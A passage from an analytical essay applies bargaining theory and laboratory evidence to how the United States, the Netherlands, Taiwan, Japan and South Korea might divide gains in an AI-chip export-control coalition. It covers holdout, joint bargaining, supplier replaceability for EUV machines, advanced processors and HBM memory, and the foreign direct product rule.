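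An outside option works differently from a disagreement payoff. If the United States and the Netherlands were equally patient and bargained only with each other, each would get 45 of the 90. A deal from Beijing worth 30 to the Netherlands would change nothing, because the Dutch would not give up 45 to take 30. If Beijing offered 50, Washington would have to match it, and the Netherlands would get 50. Treating that offer as a disagreement payoff, by subtracting it first and dividing the remaining 40 equally, would give the Netherlands 70, which is too much. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) found that the theory predicted human subjects' behavior well.

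A rival's offer can therefore raise the minimum a state would accept without raising what it gets. This result depends on the bargaining procedure. Binmore and colleagues describe a version in which a player can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer. This version has several possible outcomes, including some in which the other side believes a threat to leave.

Rubinstein's result also does not carry over to three bargainers. In Avner Shaked's example, three players take turns proposing how to divide a fixed amount, and all must agree. If they are reasonably patient, any division can be an equilibrium, even one that gives everything to a single player. Players stick to the expected division because if one proposes a division that gives itself more, another will refuse, expecting to get everything afterwards. If strategies cannot depend on earlier moves, the only equilibrium is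 a nearly equal division. For three indispensable states, 30 each is a convenient reference point, but their expectations of one another could support a very different division.

### The advantage of signing last

A coalition's organiser may have to sign up members one at a time, instead of bargaining with everyone over a single agreement as assumed so far. Suppose the United States is the organiser and needs three suppliers, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, to create a surplus of 90. It makes a concession to each supplier when that supplier signs, and can't take it back. At each step, the United States and the supplier divide equally what they expect to gain from then on.

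When only the last supplier is missing, the organiser cannot recover its earlier concessions whether or not that supplier signs. The two therefore split the full 90 equally, taking 45 each. When it bargains with the second supplier, the organiser expects only 45 from completing the coalition, so the second supplier gets half of that, 22.5. The first supplier gets half of the remaining 22.5, which leaves the organiser with 11.25.

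| Type of contract | First to sign | Second to sign | Last to sign | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession paid at signing | 11.25 | 22.5 | 45 | 11.25 |
| Takes effect only when all have signed | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

Miceli and Segerson (2011) developed this model in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem* to describe a developer buying neighbouring plots of land. Each seller gets twice as much as the one before, so every seller would like to be last. The organiser's share halves with each additional supplier, so with six indispensable suppliers it would keep about 1.4 of the 90.

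Some worthwhile coalitions never get started. Suppose joining costs each of three suppliers 10, and the full coalition is worth 60 before those costs, while an incomplete one is worth nothing. The coalition should go ahead, since the costs total only 30. But the last supplier would receive 35 and the second 17.5, leaving the organiser 7.5 for the first supplier, which won't sign for less than 10. By Miceli and Segerson's formula, the coalition would have to be worth at least 70 for the organiser to begin.

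The failure occurs because a single supplier's membership is worth less to the organiser than it costs the supplier. An organiser that stops halfway therefore loses money, and the remaining suppliers know it. If each membership were worth at least its cost even without the others, the last supplier to sign would still get the most, but the organiser would complete every worthwhile coalition.

Contracts that take effect only when everyone has signed remove both problems. If the last supplier refuses, the organiser owes the others nothing, so its bargaining position is no weaker than at the start. Each of the four parties then gets 22.5. Miceli and Segerson show that a right to cancel earlier purchases and option contracts, which let the buyer decide later whether to buy at an agreed price, have the same effect.

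A drawback of such contracts is that suppliers may hesitate to invest, because a conditional agreement is harder to plan around than a firm one. For instance, if the Dutch government signed a conditional agreement, ASML would not know whether to look for customers to replace those it would lose in China.

The organiser may also invest too little before the talks begin. Building an inspection system beforehand would make the coalition more valuable, but the suppliers would take most of the increase. With three suppliers who are paid at signing, the organiser keeps only an eighth of any added value, so it would stop investing once another dollar added less than eight dollars to the coalition's value. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and unlike holdout, it can arise with a single supplier.

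Miceli and Segerson fix the order of signing in advance, but other economists have let it depend on the bargainers' choices. In *A model of seller holdout*, Menezes and Pitchford (2004) let two sellers decide when to start negotiating. A seller stays away at first only if the two objects are worth more together than separately, and is more likely to stay away as the extra value of having both increases. In *Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete Information*, Cai (2000) found that when one player bargains with the others in turn, delays can become much longer as the number of parties rises, and that with many parties they may never agree. *Inefficient Markov perfect equilibria in multilateral bargaining* (Cai, 2003) presents a related model in which the longest possible delay grows roughly with the square of the number of players. Nobody in these models is misinformed about what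 the others want, so better information about Dutch or Taiwanese interests would not necessarily prevent delay.

Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta (2009), in *Transparency, Complementarity and Holdout*, are more optimistic. In their model, the buyer makes offers to all the sellers at once and can give up on the project. If the offers are public, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer completes the project with little delay and keeps about half of the surplus. If each seller sees only its own offer, the talks collapse. The buyer's threat to give up is credible only if the sellers can see that it has not already bought most of what it needs. An organiser that publishes its offer to each state might therefore do better than one that negotiates in private, although the model also has equilibria with public offers in which the project fails.

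The buyer does better still when it needs the last seller less. If it can get more than half of the project's full value without that seller, there is an equilibrium in which it keeps the whole surplus, whether or not the offers are public. For example, an organiser that could get 50 without Japan would rather do so than give Japan half of the full 90 and keep 45. Any of the suppliers could be last, so this weakens the bargaining position of all of them.

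Going last within a group can even be a disadvantage if the buyer has a substitute for the whole group. *Procurement Auctions with Best and Final Offers* (2025) gives the example of a buyer who wants either a fork or a pair of chopsticks. The fork costs its seller $50, and each chopstick costs its seller $10. The sellers name their prices publicly in turn, and the fork seller goes last. The fork seller can go as low as $50, so if the first chopstick seller asks for $40, the second can ask for only $10. The first makes a $30 profit and the second makes nothing. Similarly, if Washington had an expensive alternative to both the Netherlands and Taiwan, whichever of them stated its demands first could take most of the available gain.

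The two models differ in how the parties set the price. In Miceli and Segerson's model, the buyer negotiates with each seller and they divide the gain equally. In the chopstick example, the sellers announce prices and have to keep the total below a fixed limit. Therefore, neither order of signing is always better for a chokepoint state.

Governments can sometimes avoid holdout by using eminent domain to force owners to sell. Miceli and Segerson (2007), in *A Bargaining Model of Holdouts and Takings*, found that if a developer can use this power, all the owners bargain and there is no delay. However, the owners may accept less than their land is worth to them, so the developer may acquire too much. The foreign direct product rule is the closest American equivalent for chips. It is harsher in one way, because the United States can restrict a foreign company's exports without paying for the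 lost sales, while a government that takes land normally has to compensate the owner.

### How several vetoes reduce the total

In these examples, the parties either share a fixed surplus or fail to reach an agreement. When each veto holder can set a price on every unit sold, they may reach a smaller agreement than they should. The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot showed this in 1838 with the example of a brass maker who has to buy copper from one monopolist and zinc from another.

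Suppose buyers want 1 − P units of a product at a total price of P, and the product costs nothing to make. A single seller earns P × (1 − P), which is largest when P is 1/2. It then sells 1/2 a unit and earns 1/4. Now suppose three sellers each control one essential part and set their prices separately. If two of them charge 1/4 each, the third earns the most by charging 1/4 too. The total price is then 3/4, they sell only 1/4 of a unit, and together they earn 3/16. The three sellers together earn less than the single seller would, and buyers pay a higher price.

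Each seller ignores the damage it does to the other two. If it raises its price, it keeps all the extra revenue on the remaining sales but bears only part of the loss from selling less. The problem gets worse with more sellers. With n sellers, the total price is n/(n + 1), so six would together charge 6/7 and sell only 1/7.

The same could happen if the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan each attached their own fees or conditions to every AI chip sold to approved buyers. Each government's requirements might be reasonable on their own, but together they could discourage many purchases that all three governments wanted to allow. A coalition that wants to keep chips scarce could benefit from some of this reduction, but the reduction would be accidental and would affect trusted buyers along with everyone else.

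The legal scholar Michael Heller used the term *anticommons* for a scarce resource that several owners can each prevent others from using. Such a resource goes to waste through underuse, the opposite of the overuse that exhausts a commons. Miceli and Segerson recount that Heller also described a "one-way ratchet", in which dividing land rights is easier than recombining them. Export controls may work similarly. A government can add a licensing requirement by itself, but a company that needs several licences benefits little when only one government removes its requirement.

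In *Concordance among Holdouts* (2010), Kominers and Weyl observe that fully respecting the rights of many sellers eventually ends all trade. They propose dividing the profits according to shares set in advance and taxing the sellers for the harm their decisions do to one another. A coalition could use the first part by agreeing on one joint licence fee and fixed national shares before any sales. No government could then increase its share by adding a charge. The governments would still have to bargain over the shares, but only once.

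### Commitments and domestic politics

If a state could bind itself never to accept less than a certain share, its partners would have to choose between meeting that demand and getting nothing. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described bargaining as a "struggle to establish commitments to favorable bargaining positions" (quoted by Binmore and colleagues). Schelling also gave many examples of how hard such commitments are to make. When a government calls its latest offer final, the other side can still wait to see whether it makes another.

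Domestic politics can make the claim more believable. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in 1988 that governments play a *two-level game*, negotiating with foreign governments while looking for terms they can get approved at home. A narrower range of terms acceptable at home can help a government abroad, because the other side has to stay within that range to get an agreement. But a narrower range also makes the negotiations more likely to fail.

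In the earlier case, the United States and the Netherlands divide 90 by themselves and would normally get 45 each. If the Dutch parliament would reject anything below 60, the United States does best to give the Netherlands 60 and keep 30. But if Congress would also reject anything below 40, the two minimum shares add up to 100 and no deal is possible. When more states hold vetoes, smaller demands can prevent an agreement. If three indispensable states were dividing 90, they could not agree if each legislature insisted on 31, just above the equal share of 30.

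A government may be able to commit itself to a position without a vote in parliament. Sjoerdsma's statement to the Dutch parliament that the country would not accept dictation made a later concession more embarrassing. Washington would have trouble knowing how much weight to give that statement, because the Dutch government knows its parliament better than foreign negotiators do and has a reason to exaggerate the opposition there.

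The economist Vincent Crawford modelled commitments that a bargainer can abandon at a loss, when neither side knows the size of that loss when it makes its demand. Binmore and colleagues report that deadlock can occur in this model and does not necessarily become less likely as the loss from backing down grows. Each side may take a firm position in the hope that the other will find it easier to retreat, and then both may find that they would lose too much by retreating. Public statements by ministers from two governments carry the same risk, even if each minister made them only to get better terms.

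### When veto holders join forces

Two chokepoint states can get less by negotiating as one than by negotiating separately. If three veto holders share a surplus equally, two of them together get 2/3. If those two merge into a single bargainer, an equal split gives them only 1/2, and the third state's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The economist John Harsanyi called this the *joint-bargaining paradox*.

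Merging does help suppliers that can replace each other, as in the earlier example of Taiwan and South Korea, because it stops the buyer from making them compete. Indispensable suppliers don't compete with each other, so merging only reduces their two vetoes to one.

In *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, Imai questions whether an alliance must behave like a single bargainer. Two members could agree to share their combined gains but still negotiate separately, each keeping its veto. If each extra dollar were worth as much to every party as the last, the alliance would not change the division. By this reasoning, a joint European position would weaken the Netherlands and another indispensable European state only if one negotiator replaced two and the other parties no longer needed separate consent from each country.

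An alliance can also benefit its members by making them tougher. Imai gives an example in which one bargainer is indifferent to risk and the other two are cautious. The cautious two settle for less because they are more afraid of ending up with nothing, so each gets 1/4 and the third gets 1/2. If the cautious pair merge in the ordinary way, their total falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But they could instead sign a contract that pays one of them very little when their joint total is small and much more as it grows. That member then has good reason to refuse a modest offer, and the pair's total rises to 2/3. Hiring a tough negotiator would have a similar effect.

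Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, likewise found that a merger is unprofitable when everyone must agree, but can be profitable in other kinds of bargaining. In a companion paper, *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, they studied two separate markets, each with one buyer and one seller, and found that players on the same side of both markets can gain by merging. Their main example is cable companies in different areas that negotiate with broadcasters.

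Mergers would also reduce the waste that Cournot described, but the states involved might not benefit. If two of his three sellers merge, the total price falls from 3/4 to 2/3 and the sellers' combined earnings rise from 3/16 to 2/9. But the merged pair earns 1/9, less than the 1/8 its members earned in total before merging, while the third seller's earnings rise from 1/16 to 1/9. Veto holders thus have little reason to merge in pairs, even when that would make the group better off. All three would gain by merging together, since they could charge the single seller's price and divide 1/4 instead of 3/16.

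### Rival powers competing for members

States without a veto can still win concessions if two large powers want them as members. Kikuchi and Liu (2023), in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Superpowers Competing for a Sphere of Influence*, place countries on a line by political orientation, with one superpower at each end. An established superpower first chooses its club's position on the line, and small countries decide whether to join. A rising superpower can then offer its own club. Countries prefer a club close to their own position, and every new member reduces the cost for the others.

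One example has three small countries, one in the middle of the line and the other two halfway between the middle and each end. Without a rival, the established power would place its club at the position of the country nearest to it, and all three would join. But a rival could then attract all three with a club in the middle. To prevent this, the established power puts its own club in the middle from the start, and the rival gives up.

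The concession is a set of club rules closer to what the more distant countries want. By the model's formulas, it reduces the established power's payoff from 0.5 to 0.25. The middle country's payoff rises from 0.125 to 0.25 and the farthest country's from 0 to 0.125, but the payoff of the country nearest the established power falls from 0.25 to 0.125. As a group, the small countries benefit from a rival club that never forms.

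Competition does not always produce such generous terms. When small countries depend heavily on both superpowers, the established superpower can no longer stop its rival from forming a club. Each then forms a club with half of the countries and sets the rules at or near its own position. The established superpower makes its largest concessions when it still has a chance of preventing a second club.

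The model fits states such as Greece better than the Netherlands or Taiwan, because none of its small countries is indispensable, negotiates individually with a superpower, or anticipates the second club when deciding whether to join the first. A chokepoint state could ask for terms that apply only to itself, and if it expected an offer from Beijing, it could wait for it before signing with Washington.

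## Laboratory experiments on vetoes and holdouts

Suppose one player must be part of every deal but needs only one of several possible partners. As in Shapley's market for gloves, the core gives that player everything. The Shapley value gives it less, such as two thirds when there are two partners. Researchers have had students play this game since the 1970s, and the veto player's share has usually been closer to the Shapley value than to the core.

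### One veto player and several possible partners

In *Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability On Coalition Bargaining*, Murnighan and Roth (1980) put 250 male American students into groups of three to seven. One player in each group owned a right shoe, and each of the others owned a left shoe. A pair was worth 100 points, which the players who made the deal divided between them. Half of the groups could exchange written messages, while the others could only send offers. Each group made ten deals in a row.

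| Players in group | Shapley value of veto player | Average without messages | Average with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7 | 67.8 | 57.7 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 80.5 | 77.2 |
| 5 | 80.0 | 83.2 | 71.8 |
| 6 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 71.5 |
| 7 | 85.7 | 95.4 | 78.8 |

The core predicts 100 points for the veto player in every row, but only 60 of the 500 deals gave the veto player 99 or more, and 36 of those were in groups of seven. The Shapley value was much closer on average, partly because the average combines two different patterns. Veto players began with 70.6 points in the first deal, both in groups with messages and in groups without. By the tenth deal they reached 86.8 without messages but only 73.4 with them. The Shapley value lies between these two figures and predicts neither the effect of messages nor the rise over time.

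The owners of left shoes used their messages to urge one another to hold out for more. They almost never united, and only 17 of the 500 deals included everyone. But veto players demanded less when the others could talk, so trying to form a common front seems to have helped even when it failed. If the same holds for governments, just discussing their demands with each other could get Taiwan and South Korea better terms from a coalition that needs only one of them.

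Murnighan and Roth found much the same in an earlier three-player game, described in *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study* (1977). The veto player averaged about 65 points out of 100, and tended to get less if the players could send messages or the experimenters announced how each deal had divided the points.

In the three-party experiments in *Walking the Talk in Multiparty Bargaining*, talking about fairness moved players towards equal shares, while talking about competitive reasoning moved players away from them.

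Communication can help an indispensable supplier create gains that it then fails to keep. Möllers, Normann and Snyder (2016), in *Communication in Vertical Markets*, studied a monopolist selling to two competing firms. The monopolist wants to restrict supply, but neither firm can be sure that the monopolist won't secretly sell more to the other. Private chats between the monopolist and each firm brought the quantity halfway down to the most profitable level. When all three could talk openly, they reached that level, but the two buyers took all of the gains.

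### Taking less than the theory allows

In *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005) recruited 160 students at the University of Nottingham and paid them about £12 each in cash, whereas Murnighan and Roth's students earned course credit. Of the 160, 48 played a game in which one player had a veto. That player had three votes, the other two had two each, and they needed five votes to divide 120 points. Any player could make or change a proposal at any time, and the first proposal to get five votes took effect.

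The veto player averaged 80.6 points over the ten rounds, almost exactly the Shapley value of 80 and well below the 120 in the core. In the last four rounds, the average was 91.1. As in the shoe game, the overall average was close to the Shapley value because it combined early rounds, in which many players split the points equally, with later rounds, in which veto players demanded more.

Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2007), in *The Paradox of New Members*, kept the votes and the 120 points but used a formal procedure. The computer picked one player's proposal at random and the group voted on it. If it failed, they tried again, for up to 20 rounds. Under these rules, selfish and perfectly rational players would give the veto player about 118 points. In the last round, the player whose proposal is picked could take everything, so each player expects 40 points before the pick. One round earlier,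 the veto player expects 53.3, because every deal must include it, while the others expect 33.3 each, because any deal may leave one of them out. Repeating the calculation back to the first round raises the veto player's expected share to about 118.

The students who held a veto averaged only 69.5 points, or 78.7 in the last four games. One reason is that the other players held out for larger shares. The theory implies that they should accept 2 points in the first round, but late in the experiment they voted against more than half of the offers that gave them 40. Veto players also asked for less than they could have. Even when they proposed deals with a single partner, they kept only 67 per cent.

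Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, also found that players without a veto were much more willing to compromise than those with one. Committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than committees without one. According to the *Dissertation abstract* of Sung's thesis on the experiment, the money at stake shrank after each rejected proposal, by 50 per cent in some committees and 5 per cent in others.

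In the committees where delay cost little, the theory predicted that the veto player would get 92 per cent when proposing and 80 per cent when responding. Drouvelis and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, report actual shares of 62 and 52 per cent, even in deals that paid only one partner. Those committees took an average of 1.95 rounds to reach a deal. The Nottingham groups took 2.38 rounds with a veto player and 1.4 when any two players could make a deal.

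### When the last agreement stays in force

In these experiments, each deal ended the bargaining over that sum. International agreements often continue until the members replace them, so the existing terms determine what each member has to lose from a new proposal. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, tested bargaining under lasting agreements with 96 students in 480 three-person committees. Each committee divided 60 units, worth $2, in every round. A new division needed the votes of the veto player and one other member; otherwise the old division applied again. After each round, a die roll determined whether the committee continued. The chance of continuing was 3/4 in some sessions and 1/2 in others, and players had more reason to care about future rounds when it was higher.

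In theory, the veto player can gradually get nearly everything by setting the other two members against each other. Suppose the veto player and member A have 30 units each and member B has nothing. The veto player can propose 45 for itself and 15 for B, who gains from accepting. Now A has nothing, so in the next round the veto player can offer A 10 and keep 50. A partner who thinks ahead will ask for more, since each concession weakens its later position, but the veto player's share still grows.

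The students' behavior largely followed this pattern. Veto players' shares rose over time, more slowly in committees that were likely to continue. Once a veto player had two thirds of the money, it still had at least that much after 97 or 98 per cent of subsequent rounds. The main departure from the theory was that fairly equal divisions did not disappear at once. They survived 80 per cent of rounds in the committees that were likely to continue and 55 per cent in the others.

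A coalition that reviews its terms every year could therefore lose more to an indispensable member than one that settles them once. Nunnari's theory also suggests that a veto player barred from making proposals can block changes but cannot increase its share. The experiment did not test this safeguard.

Renegotiation can also hurt a powerful player. Changxia Ke and co-authors ran an experiment in which players formed a winning coalition before deciding how to divide the prize. A player with more voting power could do worse, because potential partners expected it to be too strong during the division. Governments could likewise leave out a strong state if it is replaceable, but they cannot leave out an indispensable one.

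### Buyers who need every seller

All 320 Nottingham games with a veto player ended in agreement. The weaker players had good reason to settle, because the veto player could make a deal with someone else and leave them with nothing. Nobody faces that danger in a coalition where every member is indispensable. Land-assembly experiments, in which a buyer needs plots from several sellers, are a better guide to such a coalition.

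Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, ran six versions of a game in which one person needed agreements with several others, the responders. Holdout was common in all the bargaining procedures, and responders who held out earned more on average. Both sides opened more aggressively when they had several bargaining periods instead of one, but nearly all deals eventually went through, so these groups wasted less of the surplus than groups with a single period. When delay cost money, both sides took softer positions.

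In other experiments with one to four sellers, the buyer earned less as the number of sellers increased. This fits the models in which each added supplier takes a share from the organiser. It does not show that deals fail more often, because the buyer also earns less if it completes the purchase but pays more.

Buyers may cause much of the holdout problem themselves. In *Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2017), groups lost 18.8 per cent of the available surplus to delay and failed purchases when sellers had no competition and buyers could not force a sale. Much of this loss came from buyers who offered too little, not from sellers who held out strategically. Giving buyers the power of eminent domain did not reduce the loss, which was then 19.4 per cent. An organiser that blames a stalled coalition on a greedy chokepoint state should therefore check whether its own offer covers what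 the state would give up.

Miceli and Segerson's model gives a case against paying suppliers as they sign, but laboratory evidence supports only part of it. *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem* (2011) compared contracts that bound the buyer to each seller separately with contracts that took effect only if both sellers agreed. The separate contracts caused more delay and more failures. However, the last seller did not get the best price, though the model predicts it would. When one seller earned more under the separate contracts, it was the first to bargain, and most sellers preferred to go first.

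These results come from games with two sellers, no penalty for delay and full information about everyone's values. Bargaining experiments that hid the buyer's value and the sellers' costs had longer delays and more failures to agree. Those experiments are closer to the situation of a government guessing how much the Dutch would lose by joining.

### Adding a member

Adding a member to a group can increase an existing member's power even if the newcomer brings no extra money to divide. Steven Brams and Paul Affuso pointed this out in 1976 and called it the *paradox of new members*. Both Nottingham experiments tested Brams and Affuso's examples by adding a fourth player with one vote.

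In the veto game, a deal needs five votes. The two players with two votes each have only four together, so they need the player with three. The newcomer supplies the fifth vote and ends the veto. In the other example, a deal needs only four votes at first, so any two of the three original players can make one. When the newcomer arrives, the requirement rises to five. The two weaker players then need the newcomer to make a deal without the strongest player, who still needs only one of the weaker two.

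| Change | Who gains | Shapley value | Free bargaining | Formal procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomer ends the veto | Each player with two votes | 20 to 30 | 19.7 to 27.3 | 25.2 to 29.8 |
| The newcomer joins and the requirement rises to five votes | The player with three votes | 40 to 50 | 46.2 to 59.7 | 41.4 to 52.8 |

The Shapley value predicted the direction of all four changes, but predicted their size less reliably. In free bargaining, the strongest player in the enlarged group reached 68.9 points in the last four rounds, above the predicted 50.

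The two weaker players made a deal with the newcomer and without the strongest player in only 8 of 160 games under free bargaining and 19 of 160 under the formal procedure. Having that option was enough to get them better terms from the strongest player. For a chip coalition, this means a credible second supplier could lower the first supplier's price without selling anything.

The second supplier might itself gain very little. With free bargaining, the newcomer averaged 5.6 points, and only 0.9 in the last four rounds, compared with a Shapley value of 10. The existing members got most of the benefit of its arrival. A country that had to spend heavily to become a substitute for Taiwan or the Netherlands could therefore not count on recovering the money from its share of the coalition's gains, and would do better to ask the other members to pay in advance.

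### From students to governments

Experiments can separate causes that occur together in diplomacy. Montero and colleagues point out that when a voting body takes in new members, other parts of its procedure usually change too. The European Union kept its voting weights and decision rules stable through several enlargements, but even there the benefits of membership are hard to measure. In a laboratory, they could change one rule and count the points participants earned. Experimenters can also see the entire negotiation, whereas researchers will not get a complete record of the talks between Washington and The Hague. In their study of holdout and contingent contracts, Collins and Isaac (2012) recorded every line of chat between buyers and sellers and had two assistants classify it.

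The size of a veto player's share is harder to apply to governments. Veto players in most of these games learned to ask for more within an hour, and trade officials have had years of practice, so the student averages may be too low for governments. But governments can talk freely with one another, and talking tended to reduce the veto player's share. The students in Nottingham also bargained anonymously and changed roles and partners from game to game, so nobody could build a reputation for toughness or take revenge for an unfair deal. Dutch ministers have to deal with the same allies again and defend the result in parliament.

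The largest difference may be that the Nottingham students all got nothing if they failed to agree, while the Netherlands would still have ASML's sales. *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2018) shows that when everyone must agree, a player's predicted share rises with the payoff it would get if there were no agreement. An experiment that pays everyone zero after a failure cannot measure how much ASML's continuing sales are worth to the Dutch government, or how much of that value an American threat to those sales would remove.

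## Measuring how replaceable each supplier is

A state's veto over a coalition is worth at most the money and time the other members would need to do without that state. Market share is only a rough guide to how much they would need. Nobody can quickly replace a supplier with half the market if its rivals have no spare capacity, and even a monopolist has little leverage if its customers hold large stocks.

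### Shares and replacement times

| Input | Main supplier country | Share | Evidence on replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands | 100% | ASML spent almost ten years on its newest model |
| Most advanced processors | Taiwan | About 90% of production | TSMC had one of six planned Arizona plants running in early 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | About 83% of revenue | The market leader needed extra months to get a new generation approved |

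ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 names Canon and Nikon as the company's main competitors, but only for the older DUV machines. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says the company worked for ten years before it could deliver its newest EUV model to full specification. A newcomer might need longer, because ASML already knew how to build the previous generation. But a newcomer that aimed only to match the previous generation would be copying something known to work, which is usually faster than inventing it.

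The Stimson Center's figure for Taiwan measures chip production by factory location. TSMC's first Arizona plans date from 2020, so even the company that already has the know-how cannot move production quickly.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside an AI processor, comes from three companies. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50 per cent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33 and the American company Micron at 18 (figures are rounded). One quarter earlier, SK Hynix had 58 per cent and Samsung 21. The gap between the two South Korean companies more than halved, but their combined share rose from 79 to 83 per cent. Switching from SK Hynix to Samsung makes a buyer less dependent on one company without reducing its dependence on the South Korean government.

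Micron's 18 per cent share does not show how much Korean memory it could replace. Hsiao (2026) reports in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* that memory is in short supply, and that SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers and an operating margin of 80 per cent. When producers are selling all they can make, a rival's share reflects only its current sales, and it could take on new customers only by supplying its existing ones less. Customers also have to test each new generation of memory. Kwon (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* that SK Hynix had trouble with data signals in its latest memory, which delayed approval and pushed mass production into the third quarter.

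### Power as the loss from being cut off

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, measure dependence on a *hegemon*, a large power such as the United States or China. The hegemon tells foreign firms to do something costly or lose access to every input it controls. A firm will comply only if that costs less than being cut off. The hegemon's power over a country is therefore the share of profits that the country's firms would lose if they refused and then switched to the best substitutes they could find:

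power = log(profits with all inputs) − log(profits without the hegemon's inputs)

The difference between what the firms have now and what they would get without a deal (their disagreement payoff) is also the most the hegemon can demand.

To estimate the loss, Clayton and colleagues need to know how much a country spends on each kind of input, how much of that goes abroad, and what share of the foreign part the hegemon controls. They take these figures from a database of goods trade (BACI), another of trade in services (BaTIS) and the OECD's input-output tables, mostly for 2019, the last year before the pandemic. They also need the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. If the hegemon controls a share ω of the foreign supply and the elasticity is σ, cutting off that share multiplies the effective price of the foreign input by

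[1 / (1 − ω)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

They set σ at 6 for goods and most services, which are fairly easy to replace, and at 1.78 for financial services, which are not. The formula then gives these results:

| Share of foreign supply cut off | Price multiplied by, if easy to replace (σ = 6) | Price multiplied by, if hard to replace (σ = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 47 |
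| 99% | 2.5 | 367 |

Power rises steeply as control of the supply becomes nearly complete, but mainly for inputs that are hard to replace. Increasing control from 85 to 95 per cent quadruples the price in the last column but raises it by only about a quarter in the middle one. The loss to the whole economy is much smaller than these prices suggest, because firms spend little on most inputs and can turn to domestic ones. At 100 per cent the formula gives an infinite price, so it can't measure the loss for EUV machines, which depends on what a buyer can do without them.

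Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) conclude in a less technical article, *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, that an alternative supplier with just 10 per cent of the market lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of a hegemon's coercion. The new supplier does not gain the power the hegemon loses, because a country can also do without a supplier that small. If this holds for chip equipment, a coalition could considerably weaken a chokepoint state's position with a second supplier, even one far too small to replace the first.

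Clayton and colleagues' example of such a loss is Russia, which built its own payment messaging system after Western sanctions in 2014. In their preferred data, the share of Russia's imported financial services that came from the United States and its allies fell from about 93 to 84 per cent, and the allies' financial power over Russia roughly halved. Part of the decline came from Russia buying less foreign finance altogether. The data are also poor, and one of the four series they compare shows hardly any fall in the share, so the example illustrates the formula but is weak evidence for it.

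Their estimates for three chokepoint states, as percentages of profits, are:

| Hegemon | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| China | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Profits are about a fifth of income in the model, so the American figure for Taiwan corresponds to roughly 0.7 per cent of national income. Against China, the United States has a power of only 0.6 alone but 4.2 with a group of allies that includes Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the euro countries. Adding the allies makes the threat almost seven times as large, which gives a rough idea of how much they contribute to a coalition against China.

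None of these numbers measures the Dutch or Taiwanese veto, because only a hegemon can cut off exports in the model. The data are also too coarse. Even the more detailed version puts computers, electronics and optical equipment in one category, with an elasticity of 6.4 or 8.1 depending on the source, so an AI processor gets the same elasticity as a keyboard. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that broad categories hide chokepoints. They also leave out the time it takes to build new capacity, which is the main reason TSMC is hard to replace.

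### Vetoes inside ASML and TSMC

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and mirrors then guide the light to the silicon wafer. Two German companies supply the laser (Trumpf) and the mirrors (Zeiss), and other parts of the light source come from ASML's plant in San Diego. ASML says that Zeiss is its only supplier of optics and that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. It also says that without Zeiss it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business.

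Germany and the United States could therefore stop the production of EUV machines, as the Netherlands could. A coalition that wants to obtain the machines needs all three countries, so the Dutch have to share their leverage. If the coalition wants to keep the machines from China, any one of the three could in principle be enough, by refusing to supply parts unless ASML agreed not to sell there. Every country that can make a product has to agree to withhold it, as with the older DUV machines made in the Netherlands and Japan, unless one country can stop production by withholding an essential part.

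TSMC likewise depends on ASML's lithography machines and American etching tools. ASML in turn depends on TSMC and the surrounding region. Customers in Taiwan accounted for 25.5 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025 and customers in South Korea for 25.0 per cent, and ASML has manufacturing sites in both places.

According to *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), one country has substantial power over another if it can disrupt a supply chain that provides much of the other's income, while its own income comes from many chains. Taiwan only partly fits this description. It could disrupt the American AI industry, but its own economy relies heavily on the same chips and would suffer badly if it did, so its 90 per cent share probably overstates what it could demand. A trade surplus would not help it much either, since *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) finds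 that trade balances explain almost none of the differences in power between countries.

### How American parts become a counter-threat

The United States can use its place in ASML's supply chain through the foreign direct product rule. Applied to a machine that ASML wants to send to China, the rule works in four steps:

1. US officials look for a link to American technology. The machine may contain certain American parts, or ASML or its suppliers may have used certain American technology, software or equipment to make it.
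2. They check the destination and the user. The same machine may need an American licence for a factory in China and none for one in Taiwan.
3. If the rule covers the sale, ASML has to get a licence from the US Commerce Department, even if the machine never enters the United States and the Dutch government has already approved the export.
4. If ASML ships without a licence, the United States can fine or prosecute it and restrict its access to American parts and technology.

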